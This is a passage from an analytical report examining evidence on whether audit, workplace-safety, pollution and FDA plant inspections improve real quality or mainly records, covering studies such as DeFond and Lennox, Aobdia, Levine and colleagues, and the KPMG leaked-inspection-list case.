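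Neither she nor Detzen and colleagues tested random selection, so the question remains open. The evidence that auditors shift their hours is more direct, because the researchers varied inspection risk and saw experienced auditors change their plans. The evidence on anxiety comes from correlations among students. This favours at least some random selection. The PCAOB already does some, but with a dozen random selections at PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2025, a partner whose client attracts little attention may still feel fairly safe from inspection.

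### Checklists and prefilled forms

Inspections also affect the forms that auditors fill in. PCAOB staff have given firms credit for new mandatory templates and checklists, and businesses told the European Commission that auditors had focused more on checklists to satisfy inspectors. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) cites those complaints and tests whether a checklist about one matter can affect an auditor's judgement about another.

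Fifty-five auditors from two Dutch offices of a Big Four audit firm each read two cases about an invented company. In one, the company used a loss on a patent to lower its profit and build a hidden reserve, and in the other it used a construction contract to raise its profit. Both treatments were aggressive, though neither explicitly broke the accounting standards. Half the auditors first went through a checklist of required disclosures, with 14 items for the patent and 11 for the contract. All the auditors then rated how acceptable the accounting was on an eleven-point scale.

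The checklist asked only whether the company had disclosed certain facts and gave no information about whether the accounting method was appropriate. Even so, the average rating for the patent case was 6.22 among auditors who used the checklist and 4.21 among those who did not. For the construction contract, the averages were 5.78 and 4.21. The effect was stronger among auditors who had been told management hired them than among those working for an independent audit committee. Who hired the auditor made no significant difference by itself, which fits the idea that people use a completed form as an excuse to reach the convenient answer.

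The checklist made auditors more lenient toward aggressive accounting, but the number of items they marked as undisclosed did not correlate with their ratings. This suggests that going through the list affected the ratings more than what auditors found on it, although the sample is too small to be sure. Fuller disclosure may therefore not explain the leniency, even though it arguably makes aggressive accounting more acceptable by letting readers judge it for themselves. Because the cases were ambiguous by design, the researchers could not show that the more lenient ratings were wrong.

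Other checklists have helped. Van Rinsum and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which an internal control questionnaire led auditors to find more weaknesses. In another experiment they describe, a form made auditors think about the harm a favourable opinion could cause, which led them to demand a write-down of obsolete stock against the client's wishes. Van Rinsum and colleagues also cite two experiments in which auditors with standard lists of warning signs were worse at spotting fraud. A form seems more useful when it makes auditors think about the decision at hand than when it lets them tick off a related item.

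Audit teams often begin with work papers that already contain last year's answers, which raises a similar problem. In Bonner and Majors (2025), *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, 111 audit staff with an average of 14 months' experience rated 19 risks at an invented client on a scale from 1 to 5. Since the previous year, eight had risen, six had fallen and five had stayed the same. Half the auditors received a form with last year's ratings and evidence already in the spaces for this year's. The rest received a blank form, with last year's answers in a separate file.

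Auditors with the prefilled form were worse at recognising risks that had changed but better at leaving unchanged ones alone. Sarah Bonner and Tracie Majors had found the same pattern in an experiment with Stacey Ritter, published in 2018. They suggest that auditors take the old rating, when unsure, as a sign of what their firm will accept, expect to regret a mistake less if they made it by doing nothing, and avoid the effort of weighing alternatives.

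Bonner and Majors also tested a remedy. Half of each group read a message from their firm asking them to concentrate on whether each risk had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and not to worry about the exact number. The message explained that auditors who overlook an increase in risk can miss misstatements, and those who overlook a decrease can waste hours. Among auditors who read it, the prefilled form no longer did significant harm. General reminders to be sceptical had failed in the 2018 experiment.

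The remedy looks promising, but the evidence that it weakened the form's effect was marginal (p = 0.063). Bonner and Majors also scored the changed risks only by direction, which the message told auditors to concentrate on, so the exact ratings might have suffered without affecting the scores. Inspectors may not notice the original problem, because a form with last year's rating looks complete. Bonner and Majors also point out that finding a missed change in a client's particular risks could mean redoing most of the assessment.

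### Safety inspections in California

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence on whether inspections improve the work itself comes from workplace safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 eligible workplaces the regulator had not chosen. They matched each chosen workplace with one in the same industry and region, taking the closest in size when several qualified.

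Inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that there was evidence the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied. This is more consistent with lasting repairs or lessons than with the theory that an inspection only reminds people of rules they will soon forget. The study could not separate the effect of repairs from that of lessons.

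The researchers took their figures from the workers' compensation system, which pays for treatment and lost wages, rather than from the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even as the workplace becomes safer, which could mislead a researcher who relied on the logs. Levine gave the example of very large manufacturing plants in the late 1980s, whose reported injury rates more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

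The team also looked for harm to the businesses and found none. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Estimated effects on employment, payroll and sales were all slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the sales data are compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. Levine put the savings to employers and insurers at $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection, a range that depends heavily on an insurer's survey about the indirect costs of injuries.

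All the firms in the study had a single site and at least ten employees. An inspector can see an unguarded saw and order the owner to fit a guard, but a weak judgement in an audit file is much harder to see. The result therefore shows that inspection can improve the work itself under favourable conditions.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, which made their effect measurable. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% drop. Random selection was probably not the best use of the inspectors' time, however. Using machine learning, the researchers estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with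 the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more than before, a smaller improvement than would be expected if inspections worked equally well everywhere.

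The researchers suspected that the random visits were poorly targeted, because they turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. To separate the value of extra inspections from the value of choosing where to send them, the team built a model in which the regulator receives a rough signal of each plant's pollution and uses it to decide whom to inspect. They estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment and found that officials targeted aggressively. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

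In simulations with this model, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment itself found the weak response to extra random visits, but the threefold advantage also depends on the model's assumptions about how officials and plants behave. The regulator had poor information when choosing which plants to inspect, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

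### What the trials imply for choosing whom to inspect

These results strongly support letting regulators use what they know to target inspections. An agency that replaced all its targeted visits with random ones would probably find fewer serious problems and prevent less harm. But the laboratory experiments suggest that auditors notice targeting and take less care with work they expect inspectors to skip.

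Detzen and colleagues studied what auditors do when they expect an inspection, while the Californian researchers studied what happened after one. Levine acknowledged that his team's method could not capture how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces. An audit firm can also move its best people to clients whose audits are more likely to be inspected, whereas a firm with one site has no other site to move its safety effort to. Predictable inspections may therefore do more harm in auditing than the factory studies could have shown.

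A regulator can combine the methods by targeting most inspections and choosing the rest at random, so that every firm or audit has some chance of being inspected. Random visits also give a fairer picture of ordinary work than visits to suspected offenders. None of these studies shows how large the random share should be.

Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomised regulatory inspections of financial auditors, drug plants or airlines. The closest is a two-year experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat. Researchers assigned the auditors to industrial plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck some of their reports. The auditors reported more accurately and the plants polluted less, but the reforms were introduced together, so the effect of the rechecks alone is unknown.

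Regulators in the other industries could run a trial without ignoring dangerous firms if they kept their usual inspections and assigned only some extra ones by lottery, as in Gujarat. For drug plants, researchers could then buy tablets and test them. Airlines would be harder to study because crashes are too rare to reveal a difference. In auditing, the PCAOB already selects a small number of audits at random, and researchers could compare those clients' later audits with those of similar clients it did not draw. Outside researchers would need the PCAOB's help, however, because its public reports do not name the clients.

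## Statistical studies of audit inspections

Every firm that audits companies listed in the United States can expect a PCAOB inspection, so researchers have no similar uninspected firms for comparison. They have instead compared firms that inspectors criticised heavily with firms they criticised little. One researcher, Daniel Aobdia, worked at the PCAOB for two years and could also see which clients' audits it had inspected. Inspectors do not criticise firms at random, however, so each result could have other explanations.

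### Opinions on internal controls

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep errors out of its accounts, such as having a second employee approve each payment. US law requires the auditors of many listed companies to give an opinion on these controls as well as on the accounts. An auditor who finds a material weakness, a gap that could let a serious error through, must issue an adverse opinion.

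The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) gave adverse opinions on the controls of 10% of the clients they examined in 2005 and 1.9% in 2010. Among clients that later had to correct that year's accounts, the share fell from 19.9% to 3.8%. Improved controls don't easily explain this second fall, because controls at those companies had failed to stop an error and most of the companies probably deserved an adverse opinion. Starting with its 2010 inspections, the PCAOB told inspectors to check whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls.

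In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) tested whether inspectors' criticism changed what auditors did. They calculated the share of each firm's inspected audits in which inspectors had found fault with the work on controls. Changes in this share varied widely between firms. It rose from 2.6% in 2010 to 48.4% in 2013 at Grant Thornton, but only from 5.6% to 9.3% at McGladrey. For each inspection report, they then collected the opinions that the firm issued between that report and the next. The working version (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) used 13,933 opinions from 102 firms.

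The statistical model controls for each firm's usual tendency to issue adverse opinions, any change that all firms shared in a given year, and features of the client such as its size, losses and previous opinion. It therefore compares changes between firms. When criticism of one firm rose more than criticism of the others, that firm's adverse opinions also rose more. When the deficiency rate went from 2.7%, near the bottom of the range, to 38.5%, near the top, the predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. Criticism of other parts of the audit had no detectable effect on these opinions, which makes it less likely that the firms had simply become more cautious overall.

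DeFond and Lennox found that the increase in adverse opinions extended to clients with real misstatements, and that the link between misstatements and adverse opinions did not weaken. This suggests that firms were not issuing adverse opinions indiscriminately to look tough, since the extra ones would then have gone disproportionately to clients with correct accounts. At the smaller firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, the increase among clients with misstatements was not statistically significant. Firms would also have gained little by looking tough, because no inspection report in the study criticised a firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion, and firms that had issued more of them before an inspection did not get better results.

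Audit fees rose too, but only at firms the PCAOB inspects every year. DeFond and Lennox took this as a sign that auditors were doing costly extra work. A higher fee alone is weak evidence of better testing, because writing memos also costs money.

The change in opinions is the strongest statistical evidence that findings improve the substance of audits. If auditors had done the right tests and only failed to record them, better records would not have changed their opinions. Firms also have good reason not to issue adverse opinions just to impress inspectors, because these opinions displease clients, who pay the firm and may switch to another.

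The study leaves some doubt about cause and effect. A firm's deficiency rate could rise because its clients' controls were getting worse, which would also lead to more adverse opinions. The result held when DeFond and Lennox compared each company only with itself over time, but this comparison would not rule out a decline in controls that coincided with the criticism. The check on misstatements also counts only those that somebody discovered, and a stricter auditor may discover more.

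The result may not extend to other audit work. DeFond and Lennox found no detectable response in auditors' warnings that a client might go out of business, although inspectors had criticised that work in only five of 2,226 audits. They could not use public data to measure improvements in the direct testing of account balances. They also could not say whether lightly criticised firms benefit from inspection, or whether the better audits of controls were worth the extra fees.

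### Effort after a finding and after a clean result

Public inspection reports omit clients' names, so DeFond and Lennox had to use firm-wide rates. Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, used the PCAOB's confidential records to follow individual audits. He had inspection results from 2003 to 2013 and, for the eight largest firms, the hours worked by staff of each rank from 2008 onwards.

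According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), audit firms spent 9% more hours on a client's audit in the year after inspectors reported a serious deficiency, relative to uninspected audits. Partners, the most senior people on the team, spent 20% more. Two years after the finding, the client's restatements had fallen. Quality improved most where the PCAOB had also criticised the firm's quality controls.

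Aobdia argued from the partners' hours that firms were doing more than adding documentation. Junior staff could have done most of the work if a firm only wanted a fuller file. But partners also review files, so they could have spent those hours checking new memos. The fall in restatements is better evidence, because a fuller file doesn't correct a client's accounts.

Hours also rose on audits that inspectors had not examined if the same partner or office had received a finding on another audit. The theory that firms repair only what inspectors have seen doesn't predict this. The increase fits both deterrence and learning, since a partner who has just received one finding may fear another or may have noticed the same mistake in other audits. But hours measure effort rather than results, and filling in a new form that the office required on every audit would also add hours.

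After a clean result, by contrast, the quality of the client's financial reporting declined the next year, and audit hours fell the year after that. Passing makes another inspection of the same audit less likely in the following year, and a partner may also conclude that the team was doing more than it had to. Firms that specialised in the client's industry did not show this decline, perhaps because clients hire them for better audits. Aobdia suggests that audits move towards the standard that is just good enough to avoid a finding, whether they start above or below it.

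Chance could explain part of this pattern, since teams tend to return to normal after an unusually bad or good year, whether or not they are inspected. It is a weaker explanation for why hours rose on other audits in the same office, or why the specialists kept up their standards.

Although 72% of inspected audits had clean results, Aobdia thought that the overall effect was positive. Each of the largest firms did roughly 1,000 audits a year, and inspectors looked at only about 50 of them, so few teams could relax after a clean result, while a finding could affect other work in the same office. He suggested random inspections to keep teams that had passed from relaxing.

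Aobdia also studied the confidential criticism of firms' quality controls in Part II of the reports. In slides for *Does the Organization and Culture of the Largest Audit Firms...* (2016), he measured the criticism of the eight largest firms partly by counting its words. Longer criticism was associated with more restatements by the firm's clients. Firms that had remedied a larger share of the criticism had fewer restatements and fewer deficiencies in individual audits.

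Firms that fixed their quality controls also spent fewer hours on the average audit, which suggests that remediation did not mostly mean extra paperwork. Hours rose only for the senior reviewers who check an audit before the firm signs it and can catch mistakes in the work. But the comparison covers only eight firms, and a well-managed firm may both fix its quality controls and do good audits for reasons unrelated to the PCAOB.

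### Inspections that auditors can predict

Large audit firms also run their own inspections, in which internal reviewers examine and rate a selection of finished audits each year. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort and Financial Reporting Quality*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that these inspections are often predictable and that teams concentrate their effort on the audits that reviewers later select. An earlier version, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, reported that partners could predict when reviewers would come and which of the partners' audits they would choose.

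Audit teams' extra effort in the year of an inspection made a good rating more likely. Teams returned to their previous hours after a good rating, but put more effort into the client's audits for several years after a bad one. There was some evidence that the extra effort also improved clients' financial reporting in the inspection year. But a firm that used these ratings to judge its audits would be judging work done with more effort than usual.

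After a bad rating in an internal inspection, extra effort led to better financial reporting only at firms whose internal inspection programme the PCAOB had not found deficient. In the earlier version, Aobdia and Petacchi suggested that extra effort at the other firms "likely involves excessive documentation". This is the closest any of these studies comes to detecting records that grow while the work stays the same. However, Aobdia and Petacchi inferred this from hours that rose without any improvement in clients' accounts, and the extra hours might equally have gone into badly chosen tests.

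BDO's internal review programme is an example of a weak one. In 2012, PCAOB inspectors examined three BDO audits that the firm's own reviewers had already checked. They found six deficiencies serious enough for Part I.A of the inspection report that the reviewers had missed, despite having looked at the relevant areas. With reviewers like these, an audit team could get a good rating without fixing problems that an outside inspector would find.

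In a survey of 107 partners at large firms, which Aobdia cites in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, partners agreed that they could not tell which of their audits the PCAOB would inspect or when. They can still make an informed guess from the client's risk. *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime* (Christensen, Newton and Wilkins, 2024) estimates each client's chance of inspection from a model of how the PCAOB selects audits. Where the chance was high, auditors worked harder, reported more weaknesses in controls and were less willing to agree that a client had fixed an old weakness. Restatements were also less likely.

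They also found that auditors neglected clients with a lower risk of inspection when their firm's resources were most stretched, which matches the shift of effort in the laboratory experiments. Auditors were also more likely to resign from clients with a high risk of inspection. A resignation may improve the audit firm's inspection record, but the client still needs an auditor and may find a less careful one.

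### Whether restatements can discredit findings

The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for audit firms, argues that people read too much into inspection findings. In *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?* (2024), Vanessa Teitelbaum, a senior director at the center, counted 4,668 audits by large US firms that the PCAOB inspected between 2009 and 2022. Inspectors judged 1,451 (31%) of them deficient, but only 37 of the 4,668, fewer than 1%, led to a major restatement, in which a company must announce that investors can no longer rely on its earlier accounts. Teitelbaum concluded that inspections confirm the auditor's opinion 99% of the time. The center's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports that only one of 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement.

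Her figures do show that the accounts in a deficient audit are usually not false. But they are weak evidence of whether the deficiency mattered, because most companies' accounts would be right even if the auditor did very little. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 companies draw up accounts with a serious error, and that careful auditors catch 27 of the errors while careless ones catch six. The careful auditors' opinions are right for 99.7% of clients, and the careless ones' for 97.6%. If a third of the remaining errors are later discovered, the careful auditors have one restatement per 1,000 clients and the careless ones have eight. Both restatement rates are below 1%, although the careless auditors missed eight times as many errors.

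A company can restate an error only after someone discovers it, and inspectors are badly placed to discover errors because they cannot search the client's books. Teitelbaum's best reply is that firms go back and address the deficiencies, and very few restatements result. If auditors ran the missing test every time, the small number of restatements would be good evidence that most of the omitted tests would have found nothing. But a firm may also respond to a finding by writing a memo, which is unlikely to uncover an error in the client's accounts. The published counts do not separate the two responses.

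Aobdia's study of audit quality measures tested the connection more directly, using 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012. Inspectors reported serious deficiencies in 27% of them, and the probability of such a finding was 11 percentage points higher if the client restated its accounts. The audits that inspectors criticise are therefore more likely to involve accounts that turn out to be wrong. Part of the link may exist because inspections themselves uncover errors.

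Together, restatements and the other public signs of poor audits that Aobdia tested explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in inspection findings. This is probably partly because inspectors notice bad work that rarely shows up in the accounts, and partly because some of their findings have little to do with audit quality. Aobdia favours the first explanation, because inspectors are experienced auditors who typically spend about a week on an audit and give the firm several chances to respond.

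Restatements are no better as a measure of trends. Teitelbaum notes that they fell by 53% between 2013 and 2022, from 858 to 402, and can point to the opposite conclusion from inspection results. Companies may have made fewer errors, or they and their auditors may have caught fewer. The single restatement among 312 audits in 2025 is not evidence of a change either, because the earlier rate of 37 in 4,668 would produce only two or three, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

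### KPMG and the confidential inspection lists

A firm can also lower its deficiency rate by finding out which audits inspectors will choose. KPMG had done badly in PCAOB inspections and was under pressure to improve. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff there obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former employees of the regulator and one who still worked for it.

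The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. According to its order, senior staff had used lists of the audits chosen for inspection to review those audits again and revise some of the work papers, so that inspectors would be less likely to find deficiencies. They did this after investors had already received KPMG's opinions, and audits that were not on the lists did not get the extra review.

The second reviews may have caught some real mistakes. But the case shows that a firm can improve the files that inspectors see, and so its deficiency rate, without improving its ordinary audits. Someone who knew only the published rate could not have told whether those audits had improved. Random selection would not have prevented this, because a firm can use a leaked list however the files on it were chosen.

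The SEC's order also described cheating on KPMG's internal training tests. Staff shared answers, and some changed server settings to lower the pass mark, so people passed with fewer than a quarter of the answers right. PCAOB staff have treated training that ends in a test as a sign of good remediation, but a list of people who passed such a test is weak evidence of what they learned.

### The fall in deficiency rates since 2023

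In both the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 26% of the Big Four audits reviewed had Part I.A deficiencies. The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and to 8% in 2025. The figures for individual firms come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) and Ho and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

| Audits with Part I.A deficiencies | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
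|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| All four | 26% | 20% | 8% |

A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog put the odds that random variation caused the latest fall, from 20% to 8%, at 1 in 14,000. This kind of calculation treats the inspected audits as random draws, but inspectors choose most of them by risk. If they chose easier audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any change in how firms work.

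Better auditing is a plausible explanation for at least the first part of the decline. PCAOB staff observed that the larger firms had required teams to work together on site for part of the week, trained junior staff more, strengthened their central experts and increased supervision. Many of these changes, which all concern the work more than the records, began in 2023, early enough to affect the audits inspected in 2024. Inspectors also don't seem to have become more lenient with every firm that year, because the rate at eight smaller firms with annual inspections barely moved, from 53% to 52%.

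The 2025 results are harder to interpret because the regulator was changing too. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The blog post notes that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and suggests that the Board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors wanted to report. The four reports were dated from 21 May to 22 July 2026, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. If one or two firms had challenged their findings before the Board or the SEC, that could explain the gap.

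The author admitted that this was speculation, and the evidence is circumstantial. The SEC's review procedure is in use, since an SEC decision led the PCAOB to update one inspection report in 2026. But the PCAOB usually posts a redacted report on its website while an SEC review is pending, and it never did so for any of the Big Four. Ho and Flook reported that preliminary findings in 2025 had already pointed to an improvement, which more lenient inspectors could explain but deletions at the last stage could not.

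International figures give the sceptics a little support. Audit regulators around the world found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected at the six largest international networks in 2025, up from 34% a year earlier, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. If new technology or methods had transformed these networks, other regulators should have found fewer problems too. But changes such as more time on site may have happened only at the American firms, and regulators differ in what they count as a problem.

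The August blog post criticised the PCAOB for not having published a study of the improvement. A PCAOB staff report followed in October. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the staff report described continued improvement across a broad range of firms. The staff report can't settle the dispute, because the PCAOB wrote it and the PCAOB's strictness is in doubt. EY's own audit quality report, which presented the firm's biggest ever improvement in PCAOB findings, has the same limitation.

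Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, express the problem as a simple product:

reported deficiency rate = chance that inspectors detect and report a deficiency × share of audits that have one

The rate of reported deficiencies can change because audits change or because inspectors report a different share of the deficient ones. Suppose that 40% of inspected audits are deficient and inspectors report half of those, so the reported rate is 20%. That rate falls to 8% if firms improve until only 16% of audits are deficient, or if the audits stay the same and inspectors report only a fifth of the deficient ones. Between 2010 and 2013, the share of Big Four audits with reported deficiencies in the work on internal controls rose from 4% to 33%, mainly because inspectors had begun to look harder.

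Liu and Matsuno plan to separate the two factors by using audit hours and other inputs as a rough signal of effort, but they have published only a proposal. Company directors could learn something sooner, because the PCAOB allows audit firms to share inspection details with the audit committees of their clients' boards. A committee could ask to see the draft report and the inspectors' original comment forms. If the drafts listed many more deficiencies than the published reports, somebody removed the extra ones. If they did not, the audits may have improved or the inspectors may have become more lenient, and data on hours and partner involvement would help to tell which.

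## Statistical studies of drug and device plant inspections

A drug or medical device can fail in ways that people outside the plant notice, so researchers can check whether inspections lead to fewer recalls or shortages. They have also studied how plants' inspection results change over time, but those data are harder to interpret because a better result may come from better production or from better preparation for the inspector.

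### How quickly quality routines decay

Drug plants depend on routines, such as cleaning a machine the same way after every batch. Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, asked whether plants gradually stop following them. They used records of repeated FDA inspections at plants around the world to test whether results got worse as the time since the last inspection grew. One of their models used the logarithm of that time, so an increase from one year to two counts as much as an increase from two to four. The model also let the effect of time depend on the previous inspection's result, and Anand and colleagues later corrected the sign of one such estimate in an erratum.

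Decay was widespread, though some plants declined much faster than others. Both inspections and acquisitions halted the decay, but mergers appeared to cause it. Pharma Manufacturing, a trade publication, explained that an acquired plant's new owner may have stricter quality rules.

These results fit the theory that inspections renew attention for a while. In California, however, injuries stayed lower for at least five years after a safety inspection. The kind of correction may explain the difference, because a guard bolted to a saw stays in place, whereas staff have to clean a tablet press correctly every time.

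The study's weakness is that it measures quality by inspectors' judgements. After a one-year gap, a plant has one year of overdue training records and unfinished investigations to put in order before the next visit, and its managers remember what the last investigator asked about. After four years, the backlog is larger and some of those managers have left. Such a plant would get worse inspection results after longer gaps even if the quality of its tablets stayed the same.

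The way FDA chooses plants to inspect can also bias estimates of decay. If it returns sooner to plants with known problems, short gaps between inspections will go with bad results, and the data will understate decay. But if a complaint sends investigators to a plant they have not inspected for years, a long gap will go with a bad result even without gradual decay.

### The pause in inspections during the pandemic

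In March 2020, FDA paused most inspections because of COVID-19, so many plants went longer without one for reasons unrelated to their quality. Emily Cuddy, Yun Peng Lu and David Ridley analysed FDA's drug inspections from 2012 to 2022 and found that foreign inspections in 2022 were 79% below their 2019 level and domestic ones 35% below, as Eglovitch (2023) reported in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*. In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones were classified as official action indicated (OAI), the worst outcome. Both shares had doubled by 2021.

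Cuddy and colleagues also found that plants complied less well the longer they had gone without an inspection, which agrees with the earlier study. But the doubling is poor evidence that compliance declines without inspections, because the plants FDA inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely as those it did not inspect to have a history of objectionable conditions.

*Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, supports this explanation. The share of inspections with an OAI outcome rose from 13% in fiscal year 2019 to 30% in 2021, but the total number of inspections fell from 1,671 to 365, so the number of OAI outcomes fell by roughly half. In 2021 FDA also did more inspections in response to specific concerns than routine ones, and inspections prompted by concerns are more likely to uncover deficiencies.

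After routine inspections resumed, the share of "official action indicated" (OAI) outcomes in 2023 was close to its level before the pandemic, which suggests that plants had not deteriorated badly during the pause. Milder deterioration could have gone unnoticed, since a plant can get worse without reaching the threshold for official action. Investigators may also have missed more problems than before, because turnover left many of them relatively inexperienced. Between October 2021 and June 2024, FDA hired 105 people into its main group of about 230 drug investigator positions and lost 105.

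### Drug shortages after a bad inspection

In 2016 the GAO reported that plants tended to develop drug shortages soon after an OAI outcome. The finding raised concern that FDA was demanding corrections so burdensome that patients could not get their medicines. Stomberg (2016), in *Drug Shortages, Pricing, and Regulatory Activity*, also found that shortage rates were related to FDA inspections and citations. He suggested that the link might last only while the industry adjusted to a different level of quality, and warned that other factors probably affected shortages too.

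Wang, Ball and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*. They obtained about 20 years of inspection data through a freedom of information request and joined them to shortage records from the University of Utah's drug information service. According to *Study: Unfavorable FDA inspection outcomes associated with fewer future drug shortages* (Koon, 2025), plants with a voluntary action indicated (VAI) outcome were 77.2% less likely to have a shortage in the next 12 months, and plants with an OAI outcome were 96.4% less likely.

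Wang attributes the disagreement to badly run plants being more likely both to fail inspections and to have production problems. A simple comparison would therefore show more shortages at plants with OAI outcomes even if those outcomes prevented some shortages. Her team tried to avoid this bias by using an instrumental variable, something that affects a plant's inspection outcome but is otherwise unrelated to shortages.

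Suppose FDA assigned investigators to plants by rota, and half the investigators were strict and half lenient. The strict ones give OAI outcomes to 20% of their plants and the lenient ones to 10%. Because the rota ignores the plants' condition, the two groups of plants should otherwise be similar. If 9% of the strict group's plants then have a shortage, compared with 10% of the lenient group's, the extra OAI outcomes probably prevented some shortages. The one-point fall in shortages divided by the ten-point rise in OAI outcomes is 0.1, so one extra OAI outcome lowers a plant's chance of a shortage by ten percentage points.

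The rota is the instrument in this example, and the calculation works only if the rota is unrelated to other causes of shortages. If strict investigators mostly worked in regions with reliable electricity, the plants they inspected would have fewer shortages for that reason too. The rota must also substantially affect which plants get an OAI outcome. If strict investigators gave OAI outcomes to only one percentage point more plants than lenient ones did, a difference in shortages of a tenth of a percentage point, caused by something else, would look like a ten-point effect of the OAI.

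Wang and colleagues cite research on Friday drug safety alerts, the "Monday effect" in finance and productivity on different days of the week, along with FDA's list of its offices. Their instrument may therefore be based on the day or place of an inspection. A weekday would be a reasonable choice if investigators classify plants differently depending on the day and FDA doesn't reserve particular days for troubled plants. But the day probably changes few classifications, so small flaws in the instrument would greatly distort the results. Distance from an FDA office would be riskier, because it could also affect how often a plant is inspected or be correlated with differences in local suppliers and workers.

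The direction of the result is plausible, because a plant that fixes its equipment should have fewer breakdowns and rejected batches, and an FDA task force attributed 62% of the shortages between 2013 and 2017 to quality problems. The size is harder to believe, since a 96.4% reduction would mean an OAI outcome almost eliminates the risk for a year.

*Methotrexate Scarcity Among Children's Oncology Group Institutions* describes an FDA inspection of an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant near Ahmedabad, India, which found severe quality problems, including deliberately destroyed records. The company withdrew its injectable methotrexate, a cancer drug, from the United States, where its distributor had held 33% of the market. The withdrawal was the main cause of a shortage in 2023.

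The Intas case and the new study could be compatible. An instrumental-variable estimate measures the effect of an OAI outcome only at borderline plants, where a stricter investigator or a different day might have changed the result. Intas was presumably not borderline, since any investigator would have objected to the destroyed records. An OAI may therefore prevent shortages at plants with moderate problems and cause them at plants with problems bad enough to stop production.

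FDA could also keep shortages down by discouraging plants from pausing production after a bad inspection. Bloomberg reported that in 2023 inspectors found workers at a second Intas plant making up favourable test results, after finding similar problems there in 2019. According to an unnamed source, the company suggested pausing production for the United States, but FDA advised against it because it feared more shortages. If FDA often does this, some plants will keep supplying drugs after a bad inspection whether or not their manufacturing has improved.

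A fall in shortages is somewhat better evidence of real improvement than a fall in findings, because paperwork can't repair a broken filling machine. But it is weak evidence about the quality of the drugs that leave the plant. A company that invents its test results will reject fewer batches than an honest one, and may have no shortages until somebody catches it.

### Recalls and familiar investigators

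Recalls reflect product quality more directly. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) studied medical device makers, comparing 4,767 FDA inspections between 2000 and 2006 with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants. Its statistical model estimated how much each factor changed the chance of a recall at any given time, and allowed for plants that had several recalls.

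When an investigator visited a plant for the first time, a good outcome predicted a 31% lower risk of a product recall than a bad one, according to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017). By the same investigator's second visit, the outcome no longer predicted recalls.

The risk of a recall also rose with each visit by the same investigator, whatever the outcome of the inspection. It was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The inspections included only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits, so the 57% figure is based on less data.

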